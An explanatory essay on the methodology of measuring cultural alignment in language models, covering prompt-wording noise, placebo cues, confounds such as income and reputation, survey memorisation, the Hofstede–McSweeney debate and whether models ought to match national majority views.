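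Changing only the prompt's tone moved Mistral 7B by up to 2.41 map units and Qwen2.5-3B by at most 0.11. By comparison, naming the country in the prompt moved GPT-4o an average of 0.85 units closer to that country's position in Tao and colleagues' study. A researcher who used a friendly prompt could therefore place some models quite differently on the map from one who used another tone.

Rewording a question to avoid refusals can make the answers noisier. AceGPT sometimes refused to say how important God was, so Nguyen and Ahmad first asked about "the role of God". This made the question the noisiest of the ten, with a median ratio of 1.45. When they went back to the survey's own wording, the median fell to 0.95.

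### A ratio that depends on the other models

The "signal" in this ratio is the spread between models, so a model's score depends on which other models the researchers chose. In the table, the invented model's answers stay the same and only the comparison models change.

| The other models | Spread between models | Noise-to-signal ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Very similar to one another | 0.3 | 4.0 |
| Moderately different | 1.0 | 1.2 |
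| Very different | 3.0 | 0.4 |

The ratio can be high because the models are similar, even when the measurement is good enough for its purpose. If twelve models all rated the justifiability of homosexuality between 7.5 and 8.5, the ratio could easily exceed 1. Yet every answer would be far closer to the Dutch average of 9.03 than to the Turkish average of 2.08. The noise would make it hard to rank the models, but not to see which country they resemble. A ratio meant to test that resemblance should use the spread between countries as its denominator.

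This matters for Nguyen and Ahmad's recommendation to leave questions with a ratio above 1 out of any claim about culture. For a typical model in their study, that would remove four of the ten questions. The models could simply agree on some of these, and agreement between models is part of the evidence for a shared Western lean.

Whether a ratio passes also depends on the formula for combining sources of variation. Independent sources normally combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives √(0.4² + 0.8²) = 0.89 in the invented example. The ratio is then 0.89 instead of 1.2 and passes. Nguyen and Ahmad chose the plain sum as a deliberate upper bound on the noise, so 42% is a high estimate in that respect. However, their ratios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 may be too low, because they could not set a seed for it and recorded its variation across seeds as zero.

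A question can also have a low ratio even when one model's answers are unsteady. The question about homosexuality had one of the lowest medians, 0.57, partly because four models always answered 10. Claude Sonnet 4.6, however, changed its first answer in 25 of the 29 other wordings. But its answers had a spread of only 1.23 points, so most of these changes were probably small.

A country effect is the difference between two answers to the same wording, which is the biggest difference between it and what this study measured. Both answers can move together, as in this invented example.

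| Tone | American persona | Saudi persona | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 7.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Friendly | 8.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Combative | 9.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |

Changing the tone shifts each persona's answers by up to two points, but the country effect is the same in every row. If the Saudi persona's answers were 4, 7 and 9 instead, the difference would fall from 3 to 1 to 0, and a claim about Saudi and American answers would hold only for one tone. Researchers need to vary the country and the wording together to tell these cases apart.

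### Three assumptions about cultural alignment

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested answer format as well as country personas. They used five models, none current, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. They organised their tests around three assumptions they found in earlier research: stability (trivial changes in method don't change the result), extrapolability (alignment on a few issues predicts alignment on others) and steerability (a prompt can make a model answer like people from a given culture).

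To test stability, researchers asked language models 180 questions from the WVS and the Pew Research Center, reversing the order of the options and asking for either a number or the text of an answer. The average answers of the 15 countries in the comparison had a standard deviation of 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the changes in format often had a larger effect than that.

A second stability test used job applications. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and the models then judged 600 pairs. Khan and colleagues varied whether the models rated the letters together or separately, whether they gave reasons first, whether the scale had four, five or six points, and whether the models acted as a hiring manager, an applicant or a career coach. They tested these four changes on six Hofstede dimensions, and 13 of the 24 comparisons showed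 a difference at the 1% significance level. Asking for reasons had an effect of 0.770 on letters that differed in long-term orientation but only 0.015 on those that differed in power distance.

Not all of this variation is noise, despite the paper's title. A career coach and a hiring manager could reasonably want different things from a letter, and a model that reasons first may give a better answer. The results show that conclusions depend on the method, but they don't show that the answers are random.

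To test extrapolability, Khan and colleagues had the models answer the VSM as people from 65 countries. They sorted the countries into clusters using some of the six dimensions and compared these clusters with the ones from all six. With only a few dimensions, the match was near chance for both the models' answers and the countries' real scores, so this is a problem with generalising about cultures from a few dimensions. Each model also answered for only 13 of the countries, so some of the simulated clusters may reflect differences between models.

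To test steerability, Khan and colleagues had the models answer as people from each of the 15 countries, first with a handwritten prompt and then with one that a program had optimised on half of the questions. With the handwritten prompt, the average distance between the models' answers and people's answers was 6.14 times the average distance between the answers of people from different countries. With the optimised prompt, the ratio was 1.94.

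The figure of 6.14 can't be right if it uses the same scale as the 0.114. Two countries drawn from a group with that standard deviation typically differ by about 0.16 (√2 × 0.114), and an error 6.14 times as large would be 0.99, almost the full length of the scale. A model could be that far off only if people everywhere chose one extreme and the model always chose the other. The 1.94 is more believable. A model has to pick one of four options, while a country's average can fall between them. By a rough calculation, this rounding would raise the ratio only to about 1.2, so most of the failure to imitate the countries seems real.

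Khan and colleagues also showed that the answer format can determine whether a model appears to favor some countries. Mazeika and colleagues had earlier made GPT-4o choose between two outcomes and found that it valued lives in some countries more than in others. When Khan and colleagues offered a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o chose "No preference" in every comparison of 11 countries. When they removed the midpoint, it ranked the countries.

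A model that gives a neutral answer may still have a leaning. Companies may train it to say that all lives are equal, but the leaning could appear in its other work. For example, models that gave balanced answers about who does which job then wrote scripts about men. However, the ranking alone is poor evidence of what Mazeika and colleagues called "deeply ingrained biases", because it disappears when the model can decline to choose.

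### Cues that should make no difference

Adding any words to a prompt can change a model's answer, so the effect of a country cue needs to be compared with the effect of other added words, much as medical trials compare a drug with a placebo. Mukherjee, Adilazuarda and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *Cultural Conditioning or Placebo?* for Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which are now mainly of historical interest.

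Four kinds of cue were cultural: a country, a personal name, a food and a word for a relative. Five served as placebos: a disease, a hobby, a programming language, a planet and a house number. Each kind had 30 cues in five wordings. The models answered 50 questions from each of four collections. Answers should depend on culture in two of them, which covered etiquette and inferences that Indians and Americans may draw differently, but not in the other two, which covered school and college science and common-sense ethics. If a model responded to the cultural meaning of the cues, its answers would vary most when a cultural cue accompanied a cultural question, and hardly at all otherwise.

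Only GPT-4 came close to this pattern. The other three models' answers varied about as much with the placebos as with the cultural cues. Llama changed up to 15 of its 50 science answers when the prompt mentioned a country or a food. Mentioning India changed seven answers, but mentioning biryani changed 14, which is hard to explain as an effect of Indian culture.

The models' explanations show how an irrelevant cue can change the way a model interprets a question. One ethics question was about someone who picks a neighbour's prize roses. Llama rated the sentence acceptable on its grammar when the prompt mentioned a learner of the programming language Groovy, but rated the act unacceptable when the language was Java.

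Mukherjee and colleagues first concluded that their results cast doubt on cultural prompting in general, both for finding bias and for correcting it. In the abstract of the published version, they limit that doubt to models whose answers arbitrary cues can easily change, and add that some of the supposedly neutral collections contain culturally sensitive questions. This helps explain why GPT-4's answers also varied on ethics, where they changed most on dilemmas that different cultures might resolve differently.

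Another weakness of the comparison is that it measures only how much answers vary. Country names and house numbers could change the same number of answers, even if only the country names moved them towards what people in those countries say. In *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024), for example, irrelevant details changed the models' ratings of texts substantially, sometimes more than demographic details did, but the changes from demographic details were more systematic.

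A wrong country name is a better placebo than a house number because it differs from the real cue only in being false. In Wang's simulation of the European Social Survey, the right country name made the ranking of countries more accurate and a wrong one made it less accurate, a pattern that random noise would not produce.

### Whether an effect carries over to another wording or model

Researchers usually measure a persona effect with one prompt and one version of a model, then describe it as general. But *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness* (2023) had already found that the effect of demographic prompts depended strongly on their wording and on the model family. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) identifies nine common types of wording. A prompt can tell the model "You are a…", ask it to think of someone, or stage an interview, and it can state the group ("a Hispanic woman") or imply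 it with a name ("Ms. Garcia").

In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how well the effects of 57 attributes carry over in open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attributes included age, gender, country, occupation and attitude to risk. Each question had two options, A and B. They defined a persona effect as the change in the log odds of choosing A when one attribute changed. The log odds are log(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is the probability of choosing A. If a cautious persona chooses A half the time and a bold one three-quarters of the time, the effect is log 3, or about 1.1.

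They then reworded the prompts, for instance by describing the persona in the third person, and tried to predict the new effects from the old ones. In the table, 1 means a perfect prediction and 0 means one no better than assuming personas make no difference.

| Model | Old effects, unchanged | Old effects, all scaled by one number | Old effects, scaled separately by attribute and type of question |
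|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| OLMo-3 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3 | 0.28 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Tülu 3 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

Most of the effects persisted under the new wording. Qwen3's figure was lower at first but rose to 0.81 with a single multiplier, so the new wording mainly changed how strongly the model responded to personas in general. Even with separate multipliers, between 16% and 25% of the squared size of the effects remained unpredicted. A finding that depends on one small effect could therefore disappear if the wording changes.

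Effects carried over less well between models. One model's persona effects, scaled by a single number, predicted another's with a median score of 0.47. The highest score, 0.70, came from using Tülu 3's effects to predict those of Llama 3.1, two models with the same base model. These scores pool all 57 attributes, so they don't show whether country effects carry over better or worse than the others.

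Post-training also changes the effects of persona attributes unevenly, so the change for one attribute can differ from the overall trend. Training OLMo-3 on example answers increased persona effects in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and question type, but reduced the effects of gender for all three question types.

Post-training also changed the effect of country cues in different directions in different models. Zhou and colleagues compared American and Indian personas with a stated preference, for example about taking risks. In Qwen2.5 before post-training, country mattered about as much when the preference was relevant to the question as when it was irrelevant (a ratio of 0.98). After post-training, the ratio fell to 0.47, meaning country mattered about half as much when the preference was relevant as when it was not. In Qwen3.5, post-training raised the ratio. A country effect found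 in an older model is therefore weak evidence about a newer one, even within the same family.

Post-training altered the effects of 16 psychological attributes in similar ways for American, Argentine, German, Australian and Indian personas, so measurements for one country helped to predict those for another. However, all the prompts were in English.

### Effects that survive a change of method

Not every country effect is noise. The difference between JEV's Saudi and American personas kept its overall direction in all eight request designs. If the country made no difference and the designs were independent, the chance of all eight pointing in the expected direction would be 1 in 256. The designs share questions and personas, so they are not fully independent, but random variation is still a poor explanation.

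The pattern in JEV's default answers was a little less robust. They were closer to its American personas than to its Saudi ones in 15 of 16 combinations of design and language. The exception was the Arabic prompt for a prediction about an undescribed respondent, where they fell about halfway between the two.

A country effect can be consistent and still be wrong. JEV's Saudi personas scored lower than its American ones on long-term orientation in both languages, but Hofstede's published score is higher for Saudi Arabia. The Saudi personas gave more importance to doing a service to a friend and expressed more national pride, both of which count as signs of a short-term orientation in the VSM.

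Zhou and colleagues found a similar problem in American surveys. Their models got the direction of differences between demographic groups right only 57% to 70% of the time, while two halves of the human sample agreed on the direction 95% of the time. In six of eight comparisons between versions of a model, the version that responded more strongly to personas matched people's answers less well. Adjusting the extremity of the answers removed most of that disadvantage but could not correct a difference that pointed the wrong way.

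### What a study should report

A reader can't judge a country effect from one number and a significance test based on thousands of repeated calls. At a minimum, a study should report:

1. The difference that the country cue makes in each of several wordings, not only the average. Nguyen and Ahmad recommend fixing the prompts in advance and including at least one alternative.
2. The same difference with the options in reverse order and, where possible, with and without a neutral option. The prompt should label both ends of every scale, because unlabelled ones can reverse a ranking of countries.
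3. The effect of a placebo, such as a wrong country or an irrelevant detail, in the same prompts.
4. The variation across repeated calls, and a margin of error based on the number of questions and wordings rather than the number of calls.
5. Refusals for each question and country. Llama 3.1 8B refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion in all 30 of Nguyen and Ahmad's wordings, and these are among the questions that separate countries most. Counting a refusal as an answer with no variation would make such a model look perfectly reliable.
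6. The exact version of the model and the date of the test.

Studies that use the VSM should also report differences between personas rather than absolute scores, which depend on an arbitrary constant.

Khan and colleagues further recommend registering the plan publicly before collecting any answers, as many social scientists do, so that nobody can try ten formats and publish the most striking result. They also recommend having someone try to overturn the result by making reasonable changes to the method.

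A minimal test for a country effect has four conditions: two countries, a prompt with no country, and a placebo. With five wordings, two option orders, three repeats and 50 questions, that comes to 6,000 calls, about a fiftieth of the number Asseri and Asseri made.

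## When a shift can be attributed to culture

Suppose a study takes all these precautions and finds that naming Nigeria changes a model's answers, in every wording and by more than a placebo does. It is tempting to conclude that the model represents Nigerian culture. That conclusion needs five premises:

1. Naming the country caused the change.
2. The change came through the country's culture, and not through its income, laws, religions or reputation.
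3. A country is an adequate stand-in for a culture.
4. The survey of real people is comparable with the model's answers in its sample, date and questions.
5. The questionnaire measures the same thing in a model as it does in people.

Repeats, rewordings and placebos test the first premise, and Wang's test with wrong country names showed that a model can respond to the particular country named. But naming a country adds much more to a prompt than its culture.

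### Income or culture

In an invented example, an American persona averages 2.2 on the VSM question about job security and a Nigerian persona averages 1.6, where low numbers mean "important". The individualism formula multiplies this answer by 35, so the difference of 0.6 gives the Nigerian persona an individualism score 21 points lower, which looks like a cultural difference.

Income could explain the preference for a secure job just as well. Nigeria is much poorer than the United States, and anyone with no savings and no unemployment benefit has good reason to want a secure job. The model may have inferred from the country's name that the persona was poor, and answered as a poor person anywhere would. Stating the same finances in both prompts would help to separate the effect of income from that of culture.

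| Change to both prompts | What it would suggest if the gap disappeared |
|---|---|
| Both people have the same savings and can afford the same things | The model had assumed that the Nigerian was poorer |
| Both have the same protection against dismissal and the same unemployment benefit | The gap reflected labour law |
| Both belong to the same church | The gap reflected religion |
| Both live in Houston and do the same job, but one grew up in Lagos | The gap reflected present conditions in Nigeria, not upbringing |

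Another useful prompt describes a country with Nigeria's income, labour laws and mix of religions without naming it. If a persona from that country also averages 1.6, facts that many poor countries share are enough to produce the answer.

Any added detail can weaken a country effect, as it did for JEV, so these controls need to be compared with the effect of adding an irrelevant detail. Suppose that giving both people equal finances reduces the gap from 0.6 to 0.2 steps, while giving both a bicycle reduces it from 0.6 to 0.5. Finances then account for about 0.3 of the original 0.6 steps and the extra words for about 0.1. The remaining 0.2 comes from something else, which may or may not be culture.

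Income also helps shape culture. According to the theory behind the Inglehart–Welzel map, people who grow up in greater prosperity develop different values. A Nigerian who is financially comfortable now, but whose parents never had steady work, might still value security, and many researchers would call that culture. Although the prompts can separate a person's present circumstances from their upbringing, they can't isolate a culture from the economic history that shaped it.

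Actual results are consistent with the simpler explanation. In Wang's European study, a formula that used only region and GDP per person ranked countries better than the model did. A model could therefore rank countries as well as this one did by using little more than their region and wealth.

### Reputation or culture

Rewording the prompt can't remove the influence of a country's reputation on a model's answers, because the model has learned about the country only from text. Much of the text about Nigeria, for example, is what people say about Nigerians. To test whether an answer reflects reputation, researchers need topics on which the country's reputation differs from what they measure there.

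Personality is one such topic. Terracciano, Abdel-Khalek and colleagues (2005), in *National Character Does Not Reflect Mean Personality Trait Levels in 49 Cultures*, asked 3,989 people, mostly students, to describe the typical member of their own culture on 30 scales. They compared these descriptions with average traits measured from ratings of 11,479 people by others who knew them and self-reports from another 25,732. Across cultures, the median correlation between believed and measured traits was 0.04.

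People also greatly overestimated the differences between cultures. The typical German-speaking Swiss was rated 28 points higher in conscientiousness than the typical Indonesian, on a scale with a standard deviation of 10. In ratings of real individuals, the largest gap between any two cultures was 8 points.

Two people from the same culture agreed only weakly about what its typical member is like, with a median correlation of 0.17, but the average judgment of about 81 people was very stable, with a typical reliability of 0.94. A model trained on text from millions of writers probably learns something like that average. Its description of Nigerians could therefore be wrong even if it is the same in every run and matches other models' descriptions.

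Gender stereotypes about personality match the direction of measured differences better than country stereotypes do. People widely believe that women are warmer and men more assertive, and measured differences point the same way, though they are small. A model that follows personality stereotypes is therefore more likely to get the direction right for a gender cue than for a country cue.

Text by a country's own people may not solve the problem. *Conceptual and methodological issues in the study of the personality-and-culture relationship*, a later review, notes that Canadians' descriptions of a typical Canadian are nearly the opposite of Americans' descriptions of a typical American, although the two groups' ratings of people they know well don't differ. *National character stereotypes mirror language use* links these two stereotypes to the language of Canadian and American tweets. If that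 is right, a model could learn the stereotype of Canadians just by learning how Canadians write.

The 0.04 may not apply directly to surveys of values, for two reasons. People may rate their acquaintances by local standards, which would hide real differences between countries. Beliefs about values can also be accurate, such as the belief that Jordanians are more religious than Britons. The study is therefore stronger evidence that a consensus about a country can be wrong than that it is usually wrong.

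### Using a country to represent a culture

*Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 90 papers and found that none explicitly defined culture, leaving the data to serve as the definition. Of 90 papers, 37 used a region to represent a culture, 35 used a language and 17 used both. Among the 55 papers that focused on a specific subject, such as food or names, 25 dealt with emotions and values. The reviewers found nothing on kinship or ideas of time.

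Using countries is practical because survey data are available for them, and Adilazuarda and colleagues accept this approach for showing that models neglect non-Western practices. But they object that everyone belongs to several cultures at once, through religion, region, class and profession, and that the situation determines which one matters. Researchers also tend to choose the groups that Western debates about diversity emphasise. They have largely overlooked caste, which may reveal more about an Indian's life than the categories they study.

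The review also borrows anthropology's distinction between thin descriptions, which report what a group believes or does as an outsider would see it, and thick descriptions, which add the members' own explanations. Two Nigerians might both call job security very important, one because of debts and the other because her family expects a steady job before marriage. A survey records the same answer for both, so a model can match that answer without capturing either reason.

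Language is a worse substitute for culture. *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models* (Masoud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) treated answers to English questions as American, although English is also Nigeria's official language. Asseri and Asseri tested whether language can stand in for nationality by switching JEV's questions from English to Arabic without describing a respondent. The answers moved in the direction of the Saudi–American difference on one of six dimensions in the main request format, and on three or four in the other formats. Chance alone would give three on average.

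### McSweeney against Hofstede

Researchers disputed whether countries have measurable cultures long before language models existed. In *Hofstede's Identification of National Cultural Differences and Their Consequences*, McSweeney (2002) attacked Hofstede for inferring the cultures of whole nations from questionnaires filled in by IBM employees. He also accused Hofstede of treating national culture as the sole cause of what people in a country do, and described the work in his subtitle as "a triumph of faith" and "a failure of analysis".

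Hofstede (2002), in *Dimensions do not exist*, agreed that nations are not the best units for studying culture, but said that they are usually the only ones available and "better than nothing". He argued that the IBM data were meant to measure differences between countries, not to describe any one culture completely, and that well-matched employees of one company were suitable for this. The same major differences appeared in the answers of 362 managers from about 30 countries who took courses at a business school in Lausanne. They had all answered in English, so translation could not explain the differences.

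Hofstede defended his scores mainly on the grounds that they predict other measures. He counted more than 400 significant correlations with outside data, such as national wealth, income inequality and other surveys. He regarded dimensions, like culture itself, as constructs that researchers should drop when they stop being useful. He also denied believing in a single cause and conceded that economic, political or institutional factors often explain more than culture does.

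This is a good defence of using the scores for prediction, but calling a model's shift cultural is a claim about causes. A correlation between individualism and national wealth can't show which of the two produced an answer about job security, and Hofstede wrote that such correlations imply nothing about causality. The scores are also in doubt. Minkov, who wrote the VSM 2013 manual with Hofstede, said in *A revision of Hofstede's model of national culture* (2017) that Hofstede's model "rests partly on faith" and that nobody had fully replicated it. He tested it again with a survey of nearly 53,000 people in 56 countries.

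Most variation in values lies within countries, so even a perfect score for a nation would be a poor guide to one person's values. Researchers nevertheless ask a model to answer as one person, such as a Nigerian, and then score its answers with formulas made for comparing nations.

### Comparing like with like

A model's accuracy also depends on which human scores researchers compare it with. Asseri and Asseri used Hofstede's published scores for Saudi Arabia and, as an alternative, newer scores that Almutairi and colleagues obtained with the VSM 2013. The table shows the Saudi score minus the American score.

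| Dimension | JEV, in English | Hofstede's Saudi scores | Newer Saudi scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | +36.8 | +55 | +32 |
| Individualism | −73.6 | −66 | −43 |
| Masculinity | +9.6 | −2 | −19 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | +15.5 | +34 | +18 |
| Long-term orientation | −33.0 | +10 | +1 |
| Indulgence | −43.2 | −16 | −54 |

JEV's gap in indulgence is almost three times the gap in Hofstede's figures but smaller than the gap in the newer ones. The gaps in both human columns are differences between scores from different studies, so the arbitrary constants in the VSM formulas may not cancel out as they do for JEV.

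The questions put to the model also have to match the ones people answered. With an ordinary chatbot-style prompt, JEV's Saudi–American difference, measured as a percentage of the published difference, fell by 29.5 percentage points when the questionnaire was translated into Arabic, but by only 3.9 when the persona description was translated. In the main format, Saudi personas agreed 0.54 steps more strongly than American ones that nobody should break an organisation's rules. In Arabic the gap was 0.06 steps. The Arabic version is the fairer comparison with people who answered in Arabic, and in it the model appears less responsive to nationality. Asseri and Asseri used only one translation, so they could not tell whether the language or the translator's choices made the difference.

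Some studies alter the question more drastically. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) changed "Do you feel" to "Does the average person feel" to make sure models would answer. The survey asked people about themselves, but the model had to judge a national character. Terracciano and colleagues found this kind of judgement to be inaccurate for personality. The study then treated 20 answers from one model as if they came from 20 people, the smallest sample the VSM manual allows.

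The human data used for comparison can also be makeshift. Where Hofstede's website had no data for a country, *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) used a consultancy's data as the "ground truth". *CulturePark* (2024) chose the constants in the formulas to anchor the models' answers to Hofstede's old data. Anchoring can remove part of the distance between model and human answers that a study is trying to measure.

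### Remembered survey results

A model might also match a survey because the results were in its training data. The WVS figures have been public for years. A model that had memorised them would match Jordan's results on those questions, but might do badly on questions Jordanians had never been asked.

The simplest way to check whether a model has memorized survey results is to ask it for them. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) asked three models for the published results of the 2022 General Social Survey, a large American survey, and told them to answer only if they truly recalled the figures. In all ten attempts at each question, every model said it did not recall them. This is weak evidence, because training data can influence a model's answers even when the model can't recite the data. The study also notes that the models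 might have seen the individual responses.

Fröhling and colleagues instead compared older and newer surveys. The WVS data came out in 2020, before any of the models they tested, while recent American and German surveys came out in 2025, which they considered too late to be in the training data. The models predicted both about equally well, which suggests that they weren't relying on memorised WVS results. However, the American and German surveys repeat many questions from earlier years, and those older results were public, so they could have been in the training data.

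A third approach is to examine the model's errors. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) assumes that a model recalling memorised results should give almost exact figures for each country, while a model inferring them should give rougher ones. Almost exact figures would be a reason to suspect memorisation, but rough figures don't rule it out, since a model could have picked up a rounded number from a news article.

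*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) has the cleanest design. It collected 250 questions from polls in nine countries, all run between 1 October and 6 November 2026, after all sixteen models it tested had been trained. It also has 961 questions from older surveys. If the two sets are equally hard and models do much better on the older one, memory is a likely reason. The best test is a new question in a new poll, because a new poll can still repeat an old question on which opinion hardly moves.

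These tests have found little sign that models can reproduce survey results from memory, but only polls conducted after a model was trained ensure that the answers were not in its training data.

### What the questionnaire measures in a model

Models may have learned more about the questionnaire than about the country. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on four well-known psychological questionnaires, including one on values and one on moral foundations. The models scored an average of 0.94 out of 1 at naming the trait behind each item. When GPT-5 was told to answer so as to reach a given score, it missed by 0.10 points on average, while random answers would miss by about 2.

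The models had learned less of the wording. When they tried to reproduce the items, their versions were on average no closer to the originals than a short definition of the trait. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which tested 37 models on Lithuanian questionnaires, also found little verbatim recall. The model that recalled the most reproduced 4.7% of the items, and 22 models reproduced none.

A model that knows what an item measures could link both job security and Nigeria to low individualism, and give the textbook answer without drawing on anything else about Nigerian working life. Han and colleagues showed that models can aim for a score when told to, but they did not show that models do so unprompted, and they did not test the VSM. Researchers could check by replacing the item with a choice that doesn't resemble it, such as whether a cousin should leave a post office job to join a friend's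 new business. If the Nigerian persona differs from the American one only on the original item, the difference probably comes from the questionnaire.

Hofstede's standard is that a construct must help to explain and predict behaviour. Models' answers often fail this standard. For example, a model may describe a job as evenly split between men and women and then write scripts about men. Agreement among models doesn't make up for this. *Plausible but Not Valid* found that averaging many models did not restore the variety of human answers, probably because the models err in the same direction.

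### Weaker claims that remain

When a premise fails, a smaller claim usually survives.

| Premise that fails | What a study can still claim |
|---|---|
| The country cue caused the change | The answers depend on details of the prompt that should not matter |
| The change came through culture | The model answers differently for people described as Nigerian, for whatever reason |
| A country can represent a culture | The answers resemble the average of the people who live in Nigeria |
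| The survey is comparable | The cue moves the answers in a consistent direction, but nobody knows how accurately |
| The questionnaire measures the same thing | The model can predict how Nigerians fill in this questionnaire |

For many purposes, it is enough to show that a cue changes a model's answers, without attributing the change to culture. A company that wants to know whether its chatbot gives Nigerians worse career advice doesn't need to know whether income or culture is responsible. A pollster who wants a rough forecast doesn't need to assume that the model has values, but does need a comparable survey.

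JEV's results support a claim of this limited kind. Its Saudi and American personas differ consistently, and on four of the six dimensions they differ in the same direction as Hofstede's scores. The claim is only about how two sets of answers compare with a published table, so it would hold even if the model had learned only the two countries' reputations.

### Whether matching the average is the right goal

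Even if all five premises held and a model could answer as the average Jordanian does, people would still disagree about whether it should. Adilazuarda and colleagues cite research in which users came to mistrust chatbots that lacked cultural awareness and stopped using them. They also describe the fear that Western-leaning models will make the world's cultures more alike. On this view, an answer that reflects what Jordanians think is better than one that reflects what Finns think.

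The opposing argument is that a national average gives a country's minorities the majority's view. The table shows how often users would get an answer that agrees with their own in a hypothetical country where 85% of people say that divorce is never justified and 15% say that it can be.

| How the model answers | Majority users | Minority users | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign default, which accepts divorce | 0% | 100% | 15% |
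| Always the majority's answer | 100% | 0% | 85% |
| Each answer as often as in the survey | 85% | 15% | 74.5% |

Replacing the foreign default with the majority's answer helps most people. It is worse for people whose views were closest to the default, such as a woman who wants a divorce and hears from everyone around her that it is wrong. Matching the survey's proportions represents the country best, but it still gives the minority the majority's answer 85% of the time, and it agrees with fewer users overall than always giving the majority's answer. The table's figures rest on the assumption that people want their own opinion back, and they count every disagreement equally, although the answer may matter far more to a woman who wants a divorce than to a happily married man.

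Yao and colleagues found that when models played a member of an Asian culture, they matched some groups within it more closely than others, and that the favoured groups varied between communities. They recommend basing alignment on a broad range of a community's members and stating whose perspective the model should take. This would prevent one group's values from being presented as everyone's, but it doesn't answer the objection about minorities, because even a perfectly representative sample has a majority.

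The objection is strongest when the woman asks whether her own divorce would be wrong, because the number of people who disapprove doesn't determine whether it would be. It is weaker when someone asks what people in the country think, because an honest reply gives both the 85% and the 15%.

The usual measure of alignment cannot show what people with a minority view lose when a model's answers shift. In a survey where 15% of respondents accept divorce and 85% reject it, a model that switches from always accepting divorce to always rejecting it reduces its distance from the survey results from 85 to 15 percentage points, which counts as a 70-point gain in alignment. But the model's agreement with the 15% who accept divorce falls from 100% to zero, and a study would find this only if it scored them separately.
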